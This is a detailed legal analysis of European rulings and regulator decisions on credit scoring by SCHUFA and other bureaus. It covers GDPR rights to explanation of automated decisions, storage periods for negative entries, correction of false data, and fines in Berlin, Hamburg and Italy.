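Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least" where a company makes automated decisions under Article 22. Read broadly, "at least" could mean that a person may sometimes get an explanation without proving that such a decision took place, even if nobody used the score to refuse anything.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on this question on 11 June 2026. A man had asked a credit bureau for his data in April 2021. The bureau did not explain its scoring, and in January 2022 the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to do so. The lower court found that a mail-order company had looked up his score on 14 April 2019, and that such a company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments after a bad report. The lower court thought that was enough, whether or not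 the man had lost a contract, so long as scores like his were decisive in how firms treated their customers.

The bureau appealed. Its lawyers asked whether it was enough that the bureau might "somehow, somewhere, sometime, perhaps" have contributed to an automated decision about him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that a mere possibility is not enough. The lower court had made no findings about any specific decision concerning the man, so nobody could judge whether the score had played a decisive role in it or how it had affected him. The judges therefore set aside the lower court's decision, more than five years after his request.

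Legally, this follows fairly naturally from *OQ*, where the score counted as a decision only because of what a lender did with it. It is harder to defend as a way of organising a right of access, because people often ask for an explanation when they don't know whether there was a decision. An online shop that distrusts a customer may leave "pay by invoice" off the checkout page, and the customer sees a shop that wants a credit card. He would have to prove a decision he was never meant to notice. He can turn to a data protection authority, which could use its investigative powers to ask the mail-order company what it did, but a claimant in a German civil court has no such help.

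### The letters SCHUFA sent

In 2023, SCHUFA sent each claimant in the German cases a letter listing the data it held on them and every score it had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months. The claimants found this inadequate and sued for an explanation of how their scores were calculated, and for the legal fees they had incurred before going to court (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*).

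The letters weren't short of numbers. Each table gave the date and name of a score, its value, a rating level, the probability that the person would pay, and a risk rating for each type of data. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, lists the data types from the written judgments:

- general data, such as date of birth, gender and the number of addresses a person has used in business dealings
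- past payment defaults
- credit activity in the last year, such as applications for credit cards
- credit use, such as the amount borrowed
- length of credit history
- in some circumstances, address data

The parties dispute how much each of these affects a score. The ratings ran from a double plus to a minus. They could show a person that SCHUFA rated their credit activity poorly, for example, but not why, or how much credit activity affected the score.

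One claimant's letter, dated 4 October 2023, shows how little such a table can explain. According to Pfitzer's account of judgment I ZR 227/25, the claimant's probabilities of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, all calculated for enquiries by the same bank. These two figures are about 2.6 apart in log-odds, more than twice the 1.2 by which the invented debt lowered the loan applicant's result. Something substantial must have differed between the enquiries. It may have been the kind of deal, a new entry in his file or a mistake, but the letter gave no reason for the difference.

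Both scores are very poor, and a bank with a cut-off near 90% would have refused him either way. But the gap between them can help him decide which data to check first. If his score collapsed on a particular date, he should start with entries from around that date.

The regional court in Chemnitz rejected the plaintiff's claim for an explanation. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden allowed part of it in October 2025. SCHUFA did not have to reveal the algorithm, but it had to tell him how it weighted the criteria that most influenced his score and explain what the score was worth as evidence. SCHUFA appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which decided his case and three parallel ones, I ZR 228/25 to 230/25, on 21 October 2026. The written reasons are worded almost identically in all four cases.

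### Proving that the score mattered

The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed anyone. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed, in line with the Austrian judges. It accepted that SCHUFA makes a decision when it calculates a score, even before sending it to a bank, and that the process is automated. But the score significantly affects a person only if a third party relies heavily on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

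In principle the claimant has to prove that. The OLG Nürnberg (2025), the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg, took a strict view, putting the burden of proof on the person and finding that the bureau had no duty to supply details, because the bureau knows no more about how a bank decides than the person does. The court was right about the bureau, but its ruling left claimants with the same problem as in Munich, since only the bank knew how it had weighed the score.

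The Federal Court of Justice got around this problem by applying the EU principle of effectiveness, under which people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice. According to Pfitzer, a claimant now has to show that the bureau sent a score to a company and that the company or an affiliate made an adverse decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless the bureau casts doubt on that.

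In doing so, the court departed from the appeal courts in Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg and Stuttgart. It also reasoned that banks' legal duty to examine creditworthiness for themselves does not show how much weight the score has in practice. The Munich judges had relied on that duty in 2025.

Suppose SCHUFA sends a loan applicant's score to the bank on 11 May and she receives a refusal on 12 May. She needs the letter from SCHUFA, which gives the date it sent the score, and the letter from the bank. SCHUFA may answer that this bank refuses anybody who is still on probation in a new job, as she is. If SCHUFA can substantiate that, the presumption may not hold. It will have to ask the bank, which is its customer and more likely to answer SCHUFA than to answer her. Whether or not SCHUFA succeeds, she learns more about the refusal.

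The presumption will also help some people whom the bank refused for reasons unrelated to the score. That seems acceptable in a claim for information, since the worst result is that a bureau explains a score it had no duty to explain. The same presumption would be more harmful in a lawsuit for compensation or for a ban on scoring. The Federal Court of Justice didn't have to decide whether the bureau was allowed to make an automated decision, because a person is entitled to an explanation even if the decision was unlawful. But if the Dresden judges find that a score was decisive, SCHUFA can expect the next claimant to ask which of the three exceptions to the ban on automated decisions it relied on.

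The man who sued in Munich in 2025 would still lose, because without a specific refusal there is nothing to attach the presumption to.

People who get a loan on worse terms are in a less certain position. The judges wrote about a third party deciding whether to enter into a contract, but a bank that reads a mediocre score and adds two percentage points to the interest rate has entered into one. It would be odd if the applicant could demand an explanation for being refused a loan but not for being charged hundreds of euros more. One could well call the higher rate an adverse decision. The same question arises for the driver in the invented example, who pays €165 a year too much for car insurance because of somebody else's accident, which is more than the Austrian phone contract cost per year.

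### What SCHUFA would have to add

If the Dresden court finds that a score was decisive for a refusal, SCHUFA's 2023 letters were inadequate. Listing the types of data with their plus and minus signs is not enough. SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weights the types of data against each other. It must also address obvious discrepancies, such as one bank receiving both 2.13% and 22.43% for the same man. It does not have to disclose the formula or describe every step in the calculation.

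SCHUFA had objected that such explanations would reveal a protected algorithm. The judges rejected this as a general objection. Following C-203/22, they held that even a real trade secret is not absolutely protected, and that a court or authority must balance the interests involved. This is a big change from the 2014 ruling, since a bureau may now have to explain the weights in words a customer can follow.

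The loan applicant would do much better under this standard than with the letters from 2023. If SCHUFA told her that it rated her payment defaults with a minus because of an unresolved debt, and that defaults count for more than any other type of data, she could look under defaults in the list of stored data and find the €640 debt. But if her file contained two debts, a forgotten €40 bill that is hers and a €640 one that isn't, she could not tell which one led to the rejection. The duties that Pfitzer describes concern types of data, and they don't include the statement that helped her most above, which is what her score would have been without a particular entry. The Court of Justice said only that such a statement could be appropriate. A court that took seriously the aim of letting people challenge the result could still require it.

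The wording of two parts of the claim caused difficulty. The Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that influence the score "most strongly", which the Federal Court of Justice found too vague to enforce. If SCHUFA named three criteria and a claimant insisted on ten, a bailiff could not tell who was right. The claimants can now rewrite their requests.

The order to explain what the score is worth as evidence was also too vague, and rewording it won't help much. The judges thought that the GDPR's right of access doesn't cover information about a scoring model's scientific soundness. A person can therefore find out that a debt took 1.2 off their score, but has no right under Article 15 to find out whether that deduction is reasonable. The explanation helps people contest a wrong entry much more than it helps someone whose entries are all correct but who thinks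 the model scores them too harshly.

### The score that only the person sees

Each letter also contained a base score, which was 20.22% for the man whose letter was dated 4 October 2023. The base score has been the SCHUFA number most people know best, because it is the one they get when they ask for their data.

SCHUFA told the courts that it calculates the base score only to inform the person being scored and never sends it to anyone else. If this is true, no bank can have relied on the score, and according to the Federal Court of Justice the score does not significantly affect anyone, so SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The Dresden court has to establish whether SCHUFA's claim is true.

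The logic is sound, but the outcome is odd. SCHUFA would calculate a score solely to inform people, yet have no duty to tell them what it means. Whether this matters in practice depends on how the other scores are calculated. The bureau in the Bayreuth case started from a basic score and adjusted it for each industry. If SCHUFA's old system worked in a similar way, it could hardly explain a bank's score without explaining most of the base score. If the two were calculated separately, the base score was the wrong place to look for the reasons for a refusal.

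### Who won

SCHUFA won all four appeals and, for now, doesn't have to give the claimants any more information (Hesse, 2026, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*). It celebrated the result in a press release, according to Hubrig's 2026 commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"). In SCHUFA's view, the judges had overturned decisions that went too far in favour of consumers.

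Beata Hubrig has mixed views of the result. She likes the presumption, which she compares to lightning and thunder, because when a refusal directly follows a SCHUFA score, the court presumes that the score caused it. In her view, this ends a long period in which banks and SCHUFA blamed each other. But she objects to the condition attached, because someone who merely wants to know how SCHUFA assesses them gets no explanation until they have failed to get a loan or a flat. She argues that this turns a right meant to give people control over their data into a way of limiting the damage afterwards.

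Her description of the consequence is accurate. Someone who plans to buy a flat next year has a good reason to want to know now what is lowering their score, and these judgments don't help them. But even without a refusal, the right of access lets anyone ask SCHUFA at any time for the data it holds on them. The loan applicant could have found the €640 debt this way before she applied, but she could not have demanded an explanation of how much it mattered. The Federal Court of Justice had limited room to rule otherwise, since it was bound by *OQ*. A right to an explanation before any harm occurs would probably have to come from legislation. A later section covers the new German provision on scoring, which took effect on 20 November 2026.

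In Dresden, the claimants meanwhile have to match each of their scores to a refusal. If they succeed, they will get an explanation of scores that SCHUFA sent out in 2022 and 2023 under a system it has since begun to replace.

### Twelve criteria

SCHUFA introduced its new score on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA had announced this simpler score the year before. It uses 12 criteria, and people can see how many points they get for each. SCHUFA has been switching to it in stages. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany.

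This makes it easier to find a wrong entry, and it goes further than the letters from 2023 in every respect that matters to the loan applicant. It shows points per criterion, so she could see that she had lost most of hers under payment problems. It is also available before anything has gone wrong, which is what Hubrig wanted. The old secrecy argument now looks weaker, because a company that shows millions of people their points for each criterion can't easily maintain that telling four claimants the weights would have ruined its business.

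Complaints still arrived quickly. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (June 2026) evaluates case reports from consumer advice centres between March and May. The reports describe especially striking cases in detail, and vzbv warns that they allow no conclusions about how common the problems are. They do show what people still don't understand once they can see their points.

Many people were upset that their rating had dropped from excellent or very good to good, acceptable or worse although their finances hadn't changed. One person's score rose under the old system and fell sharply under the new one a day later. SCHUFA had told people that the old and new scores can't be compared directly, so some of these drops may only reflect a change of scale. One man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts felt harmed by a score of 695. His savings probably weren't counted, because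 a credit bureau records debts and payments.

Other complaints are harder to dismiss. People reported losing points because they had moved house, changed bank to save on fees, or switched to a cheaper electricity or phone contract. Enquiries by companies can also lower the score, even if the customer then pays every bill on time. One person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. The answer is probably that people who moved recently have defaulted somewhat more often. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why this person's own move should count against them. Blasek had feared before the launch that people would get this sort of answer, and under the October judgments Article 15 gives them no right to a better one.

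A 22-year-old complained that he scored badly because he had a short history of contracts and addresses. SCHUFA had planned to leave age out of the new score, but one criterion is the age of a person's oldest credit card. Another complainant wrote that the card had to be more than 15 years old. If that is the threshold for full points, someone who gets a first card at 18 reaches it at 33. Leaving out date of birth achieves little while the formula still counts years that only older people can have accumulated.

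Changing banks can lower a person's SCHUFA score. Privacy rules bar SCHUFA from using contract data indefinitely after a contract ends, so a woman who closes an account she has held for twenty years and opens a free one elsewhere can look like someone with hardly any banking history. SCHUFA has said that it is working on solutions.

People who wrote to SCHUFA about this were often dissatisfied with the reply. Some got only general remarks about the procedure. One man who asked for information and a correction in early April had heard nothing by 3 May, but the GDPR allows about a month to respond, so his case alone doesn't prove much. Another asked SCHUFA to review his score and says it replied only that the score was correct and could not be changed. If the score had been decisive for a refusal, Article 22(3) would entitle him to more than that.

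One complaint from Lower Saxony, dated 5 May 2026, is about the date from which SCHUFA counted a person's current address. The person had looked at the new score, noticed that the date was wrong and asked SCHUFA to correct it. SCHUFA said it would do so only if the person presented an official certificate of residence, which the person would have to pay for, and it didn't say where it had got the wrong date.

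## Deleting and correcting credit data: the debt-discharge cases

On 7 December 2023, the day it ruled in *OQ*, the Court of Justice also decided how long SCHUFA may keep an accurate entry. German courts had granted each of the two claimants, UF and AB, a discharge, which frees an insolvent person from their remaining debts. The official insolvency website published the orders and removed them after six months. SCHUFA had copied them into its own database, where it kept such entries for three years.

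UF and AB asked SCHUFA to delete its copies. SCHUFA refused because, in its view, the six-month limit applied only to the public register. They complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which found in March and July 2021 that the storage was lawful. Each decision came before the claimant's six-month period had run out. Both claimants sued the authority in the Wiesbaden administrative court, which referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and that court ruled in *Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22* (2023).

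### Why three years was too long

SCHUFA's only possible legal ground was Article 6(1)(f) GDPR, which covers processing for legitimate interests. The company or a third party must have such an interest, the processing must be strictly necessary for it, and the interests and fundamental rights of the person must not outweigh it. In a dispute about storage time, necessity and balancing cannot be assessed separately, because deciding whether a shorter period would be enough requires weighing what each side would lose.

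The Court accepted that SCHUFA's customers have a legitimate interest. A bank knows much less about an applicant's reliability than the applicant does, credit data narrow that gap, and EU law requires lenders to check creditworthiness. But bureaus count a discharge against people, which can make it much harder for them to meet basic needs. This harm increases the longer the entry stays on file.

The German legislature's six-month limit on publication was decisive because it gave the debtor's interests priority after that period. A discharge is meant to let someone return to economic life, and it would achieve much less if banks could still see it in SCHUFA's records two and a half years after it had been removed from the register. SCHUFA therefore couldn't rely on legitimate interests to keep the data beyond the six months.

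This reasoning ties the bureau to the period that national law sets for the public register, so three years isn't too long in itself. The result could differ in a country with a longer register period, provided that period also complies with the GDPR.

SCHUFA had followed an industry code of conduct that prescribed a three-year storage period, and a data protection authority had approved the code. This didn't justify the storage, because a code can specify how the GDPR applies to an industry but can't make storage lawful if the balancing of interests weighs against it.

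The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether SCHUFA may hold a copy during the first six months. SCHUFA argued that it couldn't answer enquiries in time if it started collecting data only when a customer asked. The Court noted that the information was already available in the public register, and that a second copy intrudes further on a person's privacy.

### Two ways to get an entry deleted

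If a company stores data unlawfully, Article 17(1)(d) requires it to erase the data as soon as possible. Under this rule, UF and AB didn't have to show that the entries had harmed them.

Even if the storage is lawful, a person can object under Article 21(1) on grounds relating to their own situation. For example, someone whose debts were discharged two months ago might explain that their lease is ending and no landlord will accept them with this entry on file. The company must then show compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. If it can't, the person can demand erasure under Article 17(1)(c). While the company weighs the objection, the person can have the data restricted.

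An objection works only against processing based on legitimate interests or a public task. A bank that needs a customer's income details to perform a loan contract doesn't have to stop using them because the customer objects.

The ruling also covers only the discharge itself. *Speicherfristen insolvenzbezogener Daten durch Wirtschaftsauskunfteien verkürzen* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, goes further. It proposes a statutory limit of six months on how long credit bureaus may keep insolvency-related data, including records of attempts to settle with creditors out of court before a consumer insolvency.

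### Debts paid late

Two years later, SCHUFA had more success in a case that looks similar. A debtor had failed to pay three debts on time in 2019, 2020 and 2021 and settled them up to 21 months late. The creditors had reported the debts to SCHUFA, which kept the entries after payment and told companies that the risk of default was "very critical". heise's *Credit data storage* reports that the Higher Regional Court in Cologne awarded the debtor €500. Germany's public register of debtors deletes such entries after payment, and the court concluded from the Luxembourg ruling that SCHUFA had to do the same.

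On 18 December 2025, the Federal Court of Justice overturned that judgment (I ZR 97/25) and sent the case back to Cologne. The EU Court of Justice had wanted to stop agencies from keeping copies of register entries after the register deleted the originals. A creditor's report to SCHUFA isn't a copy of a register entry, so keeping it doesn't undermine a register's deletion date. According to *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management* (2026), a briefing for businesses by the law firm Freshfields, the purposes also differ, because a discharge exists to give the debtor a new start, while reports of unpaid bills exist to inform lenders.

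The distinction is logical, but it has an uncomfortable result. Someone who paid in full, but late, can stay on file for three years, while the record of a discharge must be deleted after six months, even though the creditors may have lost most of their money. A discharge does come only at the end of insolvency proceedings, which usually take years. But an applicant can be refused a flat whether the negative data came from a register or a phone company, and the Court of Justice had given that kind of harm considerable weight.

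The Federal Court of Justice approved the storage periods in the current industry code as a generally appropriate balance, rather than setting a fixed period of its own. The code is the *Verhaltensregeln für die Prüf- und Speicherfristen von personenbezogenen Daten* (2024) of Die Wirtschaftsauskunfteien, an association with seven members, including SCHUFA. Bureaus that have signed up to the code may store a paid debt for 36 months after payment. The period falls to 18 months if the person paid within 100 days of the report to the bureau, and the bureau has received no other defaults and no information from the debtor register or the insolvency notices. SCHUFA has applied the shorter period since mid-December 2024.

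Missing the 100-day limit by even a few days keeps an entry on file much longer, whatever the size of the debt. If a creditor reports a forgotten €40 bill on 1 March 2026 and the customer pays on 1 June, 92 days later, the entry stays until 1 December 2027. If she pays on 20 June, it stays until 20 June 2029.

### Who gets a shorter period

A debtor must also be able to present special circumstances that justify deletion even sooner. Freshfields calls the judgment "a clear safe harbour" for companies, which slightly overstates the protection, since a bureau that ignores such circumstances may owe damages. However, the German appeal courts have set strict requirements for such claims.

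Five days after the ruling, the judges in OLG Nürnberg's *Speicherfristen für erledigte Zahlungsstörungen bei Wirtschaftsauskunfteien* (2025) considered a man who had paid two old debts in March 2024, after defaults of about four and eight years. He said he had been young and badly paid, but now had a stable income and wanted to buy a home. The judges replied that most people in his position want a home and don't want lenders to see them as unreliable, so his interest in deletion wasn't unusually strong. He had also given no figures for his income then or now. They could imagine an exception for someone who fell behind because their own debtor unexpectedly failed to pay, and who quickly settled the debt.

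A month later, OLG München's *Speicherfrist für Zahlungsstörungen* (2026) treated refused loans and tenancies as the typical consequence of negative entries, and therefore as no reason to shorten the storage period. This is understandable, since otherwise nearly everyone would qualify for a shorter period. But it gives little weight to the most serious harm these entries cause because that harm is so common.

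The Nuremberg judges also said that the man could still persuade a bank of his creditworthiness, since banks may not rely on a score alone. The Federal Court of Justice weakened that argument in October 2026, when it refused to infer from banks' legal duties how much weight they actually give to scores.

The case for keeping the data for three years is mostly statistical. In August 2025, OLG München (2025) found it obvious that people who have fallen behind before are more likely to do so again, and that the risk declines over time. It assumed that the risk is still significantly higher three years after payment, for which SCHUFA had cited its own surveys. Even if that is right, a gradual decline doesn't show when the data should be deleted, since the risk may still be slightly higher after six years. Three years is a compromise, and the authority that approved it had also defended the same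 period for debt discharges.

### Contracts without any default

Credit bureaus also collect positive data, which are records of contracts without any default, such as the fact that someone has taken out a phone contract. A consumer association sued a mobile phone company that had passed such data to SCHUFA until October 2023. The association lost in the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) on 14 October 2025, in *Zulässigkeit der Übermittlung der Positivdaten durch einen Mobilfunkdiensteanbieter an die SCHUFA* (2025).

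The association wanted a ban on all such reporting without consent. The judges found this too broad, because preventing fraud can justify sending a customer's identifying details and the fact that a contract has begun or ended. Fraudsters sign many contracts in quick succession, for instance six in a week, to get expensive phones, or they use invented identities. A phone company can spot this only if its competitors report their contracts too. Asking for consent wouldn't work, because fraudsters would refuse.

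Germany's data protection authorities said in 2018 and 2021 that bureaus generally need consent for positive data. The judges answered that the authorities had considered credit assessment but not expressly fraud. The judges also thought that a phone contract reveals little about a person, unlike a default or a discharge.

The judges did not decide whether a bureau may use these data to calculate a credit score, because the association had not challenged SCHUFA's use of them. A customer can therefore still argue against that use.

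### Correcting a false entry

None of these people claimed that their entries were false. The loan applicant in the invented example says hers is false because the €640 debt in her file belongs to someone with the same name. Article 16 GDPR entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay.

A woman who disputes a phone debt in her credit file first has to tell the bureau which entry is wrong and why. In *Deldits* (C-247/23), a 2025 case about a refugee's gender in a Hungarian register, the Court of Justice held that an authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, as far as is reasonable. The woman can't easily prove that she never signed a contract, but she can send proof of her date of birth and past addresses and ask what connects her to the debt. The GDPR requires the bureau to keep accurate data and to be able to demonstrate that it does, so it has to check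 with the phone company. If the company has only a matching name, the bureau should delete the entry.

It is harder to have one value replaced by another. Germany's Federal Administrative Court held in 2022, in a dispute over a date of birth in a population register, that the person has to prove that the new value is correct. The complainant from Lower Saxony was in this position when SCHUFA asked for a paid certificate of residence. It was fair to ask for some proof of the right date, but insisting on a certificate that costs money is harder to justify when SCHUFA didn't say where it had got the wrong date.

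While the bureau is checking, the applicant can demand restriction of processing under Article 18. The bureau then generally can't use the entry in a score, so her score returns from 85.8% to 95.3%. She should ask for the restriction explicitly in her first letter. The bureau must tell her before it lifts the restriction.

If she turns out to be right, Article 19 requires the bureau to tell every recipient of the entry about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If she asks, it must also tell her who the recipients are. She should write to the phone company as well. It may have reported the debt to several bureaus, and it has the same duty to notify each of them. If it doesn't correct its own records, it may also report the debt again. (The United States has a separate statutory dispute procedure, which a later section describes.)

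The GDPR doesn't expressly require the bank to reopen last month's refusal, even if it receives the correction. She has to contest the decision herself under Article 22(3), if it was automated, or use the newer consumer credit rules covered in a later section.

Article 19 also has a gap. If the bureau sent the bank only the 85.8% score, and not the debt, the bureau could argue that nothing it sent has been corrected. Whether it must send the bank a new score depends on whether the old one was itself inaccurate.

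Compensation is possible but modest. In *Haftung bei Verstoß gegen die Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) left in place a €500 award to a customer whose mobile phone company had unlawfully reported them to SCHUFA.

### Can a score be inaccurate?

*Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (LG Landshut, 8 August 2025), a judgment of a Bavarian regional court, rejects a claim to have a credit score corrected. In early 2022 the claimant had paid two debts, €775 left on a car loan and a phone bill that had grown to €1,734. He didn't dispute either debt, but argued that SCHUFA had kept the records for too long and that his base score of 20.22 was therefore wrong.

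SCHUFA deleted both entries in 2025, when the three years ended and while the case was pending. The judge read the remaining request as a demand that SCHUFA recalculate the claimant's scores without them, and rejected it in two sentences, reasoning that a score is a value judgement and so by its nature cannot be "incorrect". For this the judge cited only a Federal Court of Justice ruling from 2014, four years before the GDPR applied.

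The man appealed. In its January 2026 order, OLG München said it intended to reject the appeal as obviously hopeless, because three years of storage had been lawful. It didn't discuss whether a score can be inaccurate, so it left open whether the Landshut court was right on this point.

The EU's data protection authorities take a different view. Their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions and profiling apply the rights to rectification and erasure to both the input data and the output, including a score. However, a profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if what it predicted doesn't happen. In the guidelines' example, a medical system puts a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. Even if the patient never falls ill, the profile may be accurate, because it only stated a probability. The patient may still add a supplementary statement, for instance with the result of a more thorough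 examination.

Two older rulings of the Court of Justice, both on the directive that preceded the GDPR, support different answers to whether the right to rectification in Article 16 covers a score. In *YS* (C-141/12 and C-372/12, 2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The Court held that the facts about them were personal data but that the analysis was not. It reasoned that an applicant can't check a legal analysis for accuracy and have it corrected, and that the right of access isn't meant to give access to administrative documents. If a score were like that analysis, Article 16 wouldn't apply to it.

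*Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) supports the opposite view. A trainee accountant in Ireland had failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because opinions and assessments are personal data if they relate to a person. He couldn't use data protection law to correct wrong answers afterwards. But the data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if the comments didn't correctly record the examiner's assessment.

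*Nowak* fits credit scores much better. The loan applicant's false debt is like a mixed-up exam script, because the bureau has scored her on somebody else's record. Her 85.8% places her in a group she doesn't belong to. A score is also inaccurate if the software fails to apply the bureau's own formula. Neither mistake is a matter of opinion, even though the score is a prediction. The Landshut judge was right that the man couldn't have his score corrected on the facts of his case, but a score can be wrong, and the Bayreuth court's view that it is an assertion of fact is closer to correct.

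The weights are the difficult part. If the €640 debt were really hers and the model subtracted 0.6 for it instead of 1.2, she would score 91.7% and get the loan. On the exam analogy, the model is just a strict examiner, and Article 16 doesn't help her. But the analogy is imperfect, because a statistical model can be checked against repayment records. If 92 of every 100 people with a score of about 86% repay, the model underestimates that group. The bureau has the records to check this and she doesn't. Under the October 2026 judgments, she can't use Article 15 to find out whether the model is scientifically sound.

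### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law focuses on the data people provide and protects them poorly against the conclusions that companies draw. They propose a new right that would cover high-risk inferences, including credit scores. These are inferences that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions.

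Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference as unreasonable. These requirements would address the complaint about losing points in SCHUFA's new score for moving house. SCHUFA would have to show that people who move default more often, and justify counting that against someone who moved for a job.

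The GDPR contains no such right, and creating one would face serious objections. "Reasonable" is vague, because statisticians can measure whether moving house predicts default, but whether it is acceptable to hold it against people is a political question that different authorities and courts would answer differently. Bureaus would also cite trade secrets and the risk that applicants adjust their behaviour to suit the model, though SCHUFA already shows people their points.

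A more fundamental objection comes from *YS* and *Nowak* themselves. In both cases, the Court saw data protection law as a way to check how others handle a person's data, not to appeal against their conclusions. An exam candidate can use the exam board's appeal procedure, and an asylum seeker can go to an administrative court. The objection is weaker for borrowers, because a bank is usually free to refuse a loan and there may be no appeal procedure.

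Individuals are also badly placed to audit a model, because each has only their own file and it takes thousands of files to show that a weight should be 0.6 instead of 1.2. The duty to justify a model in advance therefore looks more useful than the right to challenge it afterwards, provided that an authority with access to the bureau's records checks the justification.

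## Refused cards and loans before the data protection authorities

Complaining to a data protection authority is free, and the authority can demand records that a bank would never show a customer. Applicants in Berlin, Hamburg and Italy complained after a bank or finance company turned them down. The authorities imposed fines in all three places, but fines go to the state, and none of the authorities reported that anyone's application had been decided again.

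### Berlin: a good score and no card

According to the *Jahresbericht 2023*, the annual report of Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI), a bank used software to decide on credit card applications. One applicant gave his personal details, income and occupation. The software added information from outside sources and rejected him without a specific reason. He had a good SCHUFA score and a high, regular income, so he doubted the result and asked the bank to explain it. The bank described its scoring procedure in general terms but refused to tell him why it thought he was a bad risk.

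The applicant's good SCHUFA score suggests that correcting his SCHUFA file would not have helped him. He might have left a zero off his income, another data supplier might have confused him with somebody else, or the bank might have had a rule against people in his line of work. Each case would have called for a different argument, and he could not tell from the bank's answer which case was his.

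The authority fined the bank €300,000 for breaching three provisions of the GDPR: the duty to process data transparently (Article 5(1)(a)), the right to information about the logic of an automated decision (Article 15(1)(h)), and the safeguards in Article 22(3), which include the right to contest. It reasoned that the applicant could not meaningfully contest the refusal without reasons specific to his case. A bank in this position must therefore tell the applicant which data it used, which factors were decisive and how its criteria led to the refusal.

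The authority cited Article 22(3) together with the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. It seems to have accepted that the bank could automate such decisions, but objected to how the bank treated the applicant. The case was much simpler than the ones against SCHUFA because the same bank assessed the risk and refused the card, so nobody had to prove how heavily a lender had relied on another company's score.

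In setting the fine, BlnBDI counted against the bank its high turnover and the deliberate design of its application and information process. It gave the bank credit for admitting the breach and for changes already made, and the bank accepted the fine. The authority reported no new decision on the man's application. He could apply again and hope for a better explanation, but that would not get the first refusal reviewed.

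### Hamburg: several refusals and a new form of words

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a larger fine, €492,000, in its press release *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (30 September 2025). A financial company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit standing. When they asked why, the company's answers were too general for them to understand the decisions, according to the authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*.

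The authority distinguished between what the company must tell everyone and what it must tell a person who asks. When the company collects the data, it must explain in understandable terms how the system decides (Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g), read with Article 12(1)). If a refused applicant asks, it must also say which factors were decisive in that case (Article 15(1)(h)). For instance, the company might tell all applicants that the system compares income with fixed costs. If one of them was refused and asked why, it would have to tell her that her rent was too high for her salary. She could then reply that she shares the flat and pays only half the rent.

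The authority pointed out that people often can't rent a car or book a hotel without a credit card, so refusing someone a card may count as a decision with significant effects, even if it seems minor. This reasoning seems right because it considers what a person can no longer do rather than how much money was at stake. It could also help someone who has been refused a cheap phone contract.

The company worked with the authority on new wording for its refusals, meant to make them understandable without revealing legitimate business secrets. HmbBfDI reduced the fine considerably for this, and the company accepted it. The new wording probably does more good than the fine, since later applicants can benefit from it without complaining. The authority reported finding a breach in the complainants' cases but did not report any new decisions on their applications.

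The fine made up nearly two-thirds of the roughly €775,000 in fines that the Hamburg authority had imposed in 2025 by the end of September. Outside finance, Uber's 2026 fine of €825 million was more than 1,600 times as large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links the Uber fine to Article 22.

### Italy: one refused loan and two companies

The Italian decisions show how hard it can be to find out who refused a loan and who has the file, although their outcomes did not depend on automation.

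Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, offers loans under the name BancoPosta, and Deutsche Bank decides who gets them. A Poste employee applied for one through a staff portal, and the bank refused. On 5 January 2024 she complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. Her complaint was about the use of her data, which she wanted erased, and not about the quality of the bank's reasons.

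On a shared platform, the bank had recorded her net income and the amount of her existing financial commitments. According to her complaint, quoted in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026), all Poste staff who handled loan applications could read this, as could anyone using the computer of the director of one post office near Asti. Yet the bank had promised in its privacy notice that Poste would learn only the outcome of the credit check.

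She asked both companies to delete the data and was not satisfied with their answers. Poste later told the Garante that it had deleted the data "without delay", and that every employee who had opened the file for work was authorised to do so and properly instructed. That may well be true, but it hardly answers her objection, because the employees who opened the file were her colleagues.

Poste collected the applications and suggested a suitable product, while Deutsche Bank assessed creditworthiness and made the final decision, according to imgpress' *Prestiti BancoPosta sanzione di 48mila euro a Poste Italiane* (2026). In their contracts, the two companies had named each other as processors, meaning companies that handle data on someone else's behalf. But the Garante found that each was a separate controller, based on what they actually did.

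On 7 October 2026 the Garante adopted two decisions, fining Poste €48,000 and Deutsche Bank €33,000. Both had breached Article 5(1)(a) and Article 13, which lists what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Poste had not properly told applicants who received their data, and the bank had not correctly described Poste's role. Poste defended its short notice by citing "privacy fatigue", the idea that people stop reading when notices get too long. The Garante rejected this defence, which is weak on these facts because the notice could have named the bank that makes the decision in one line.

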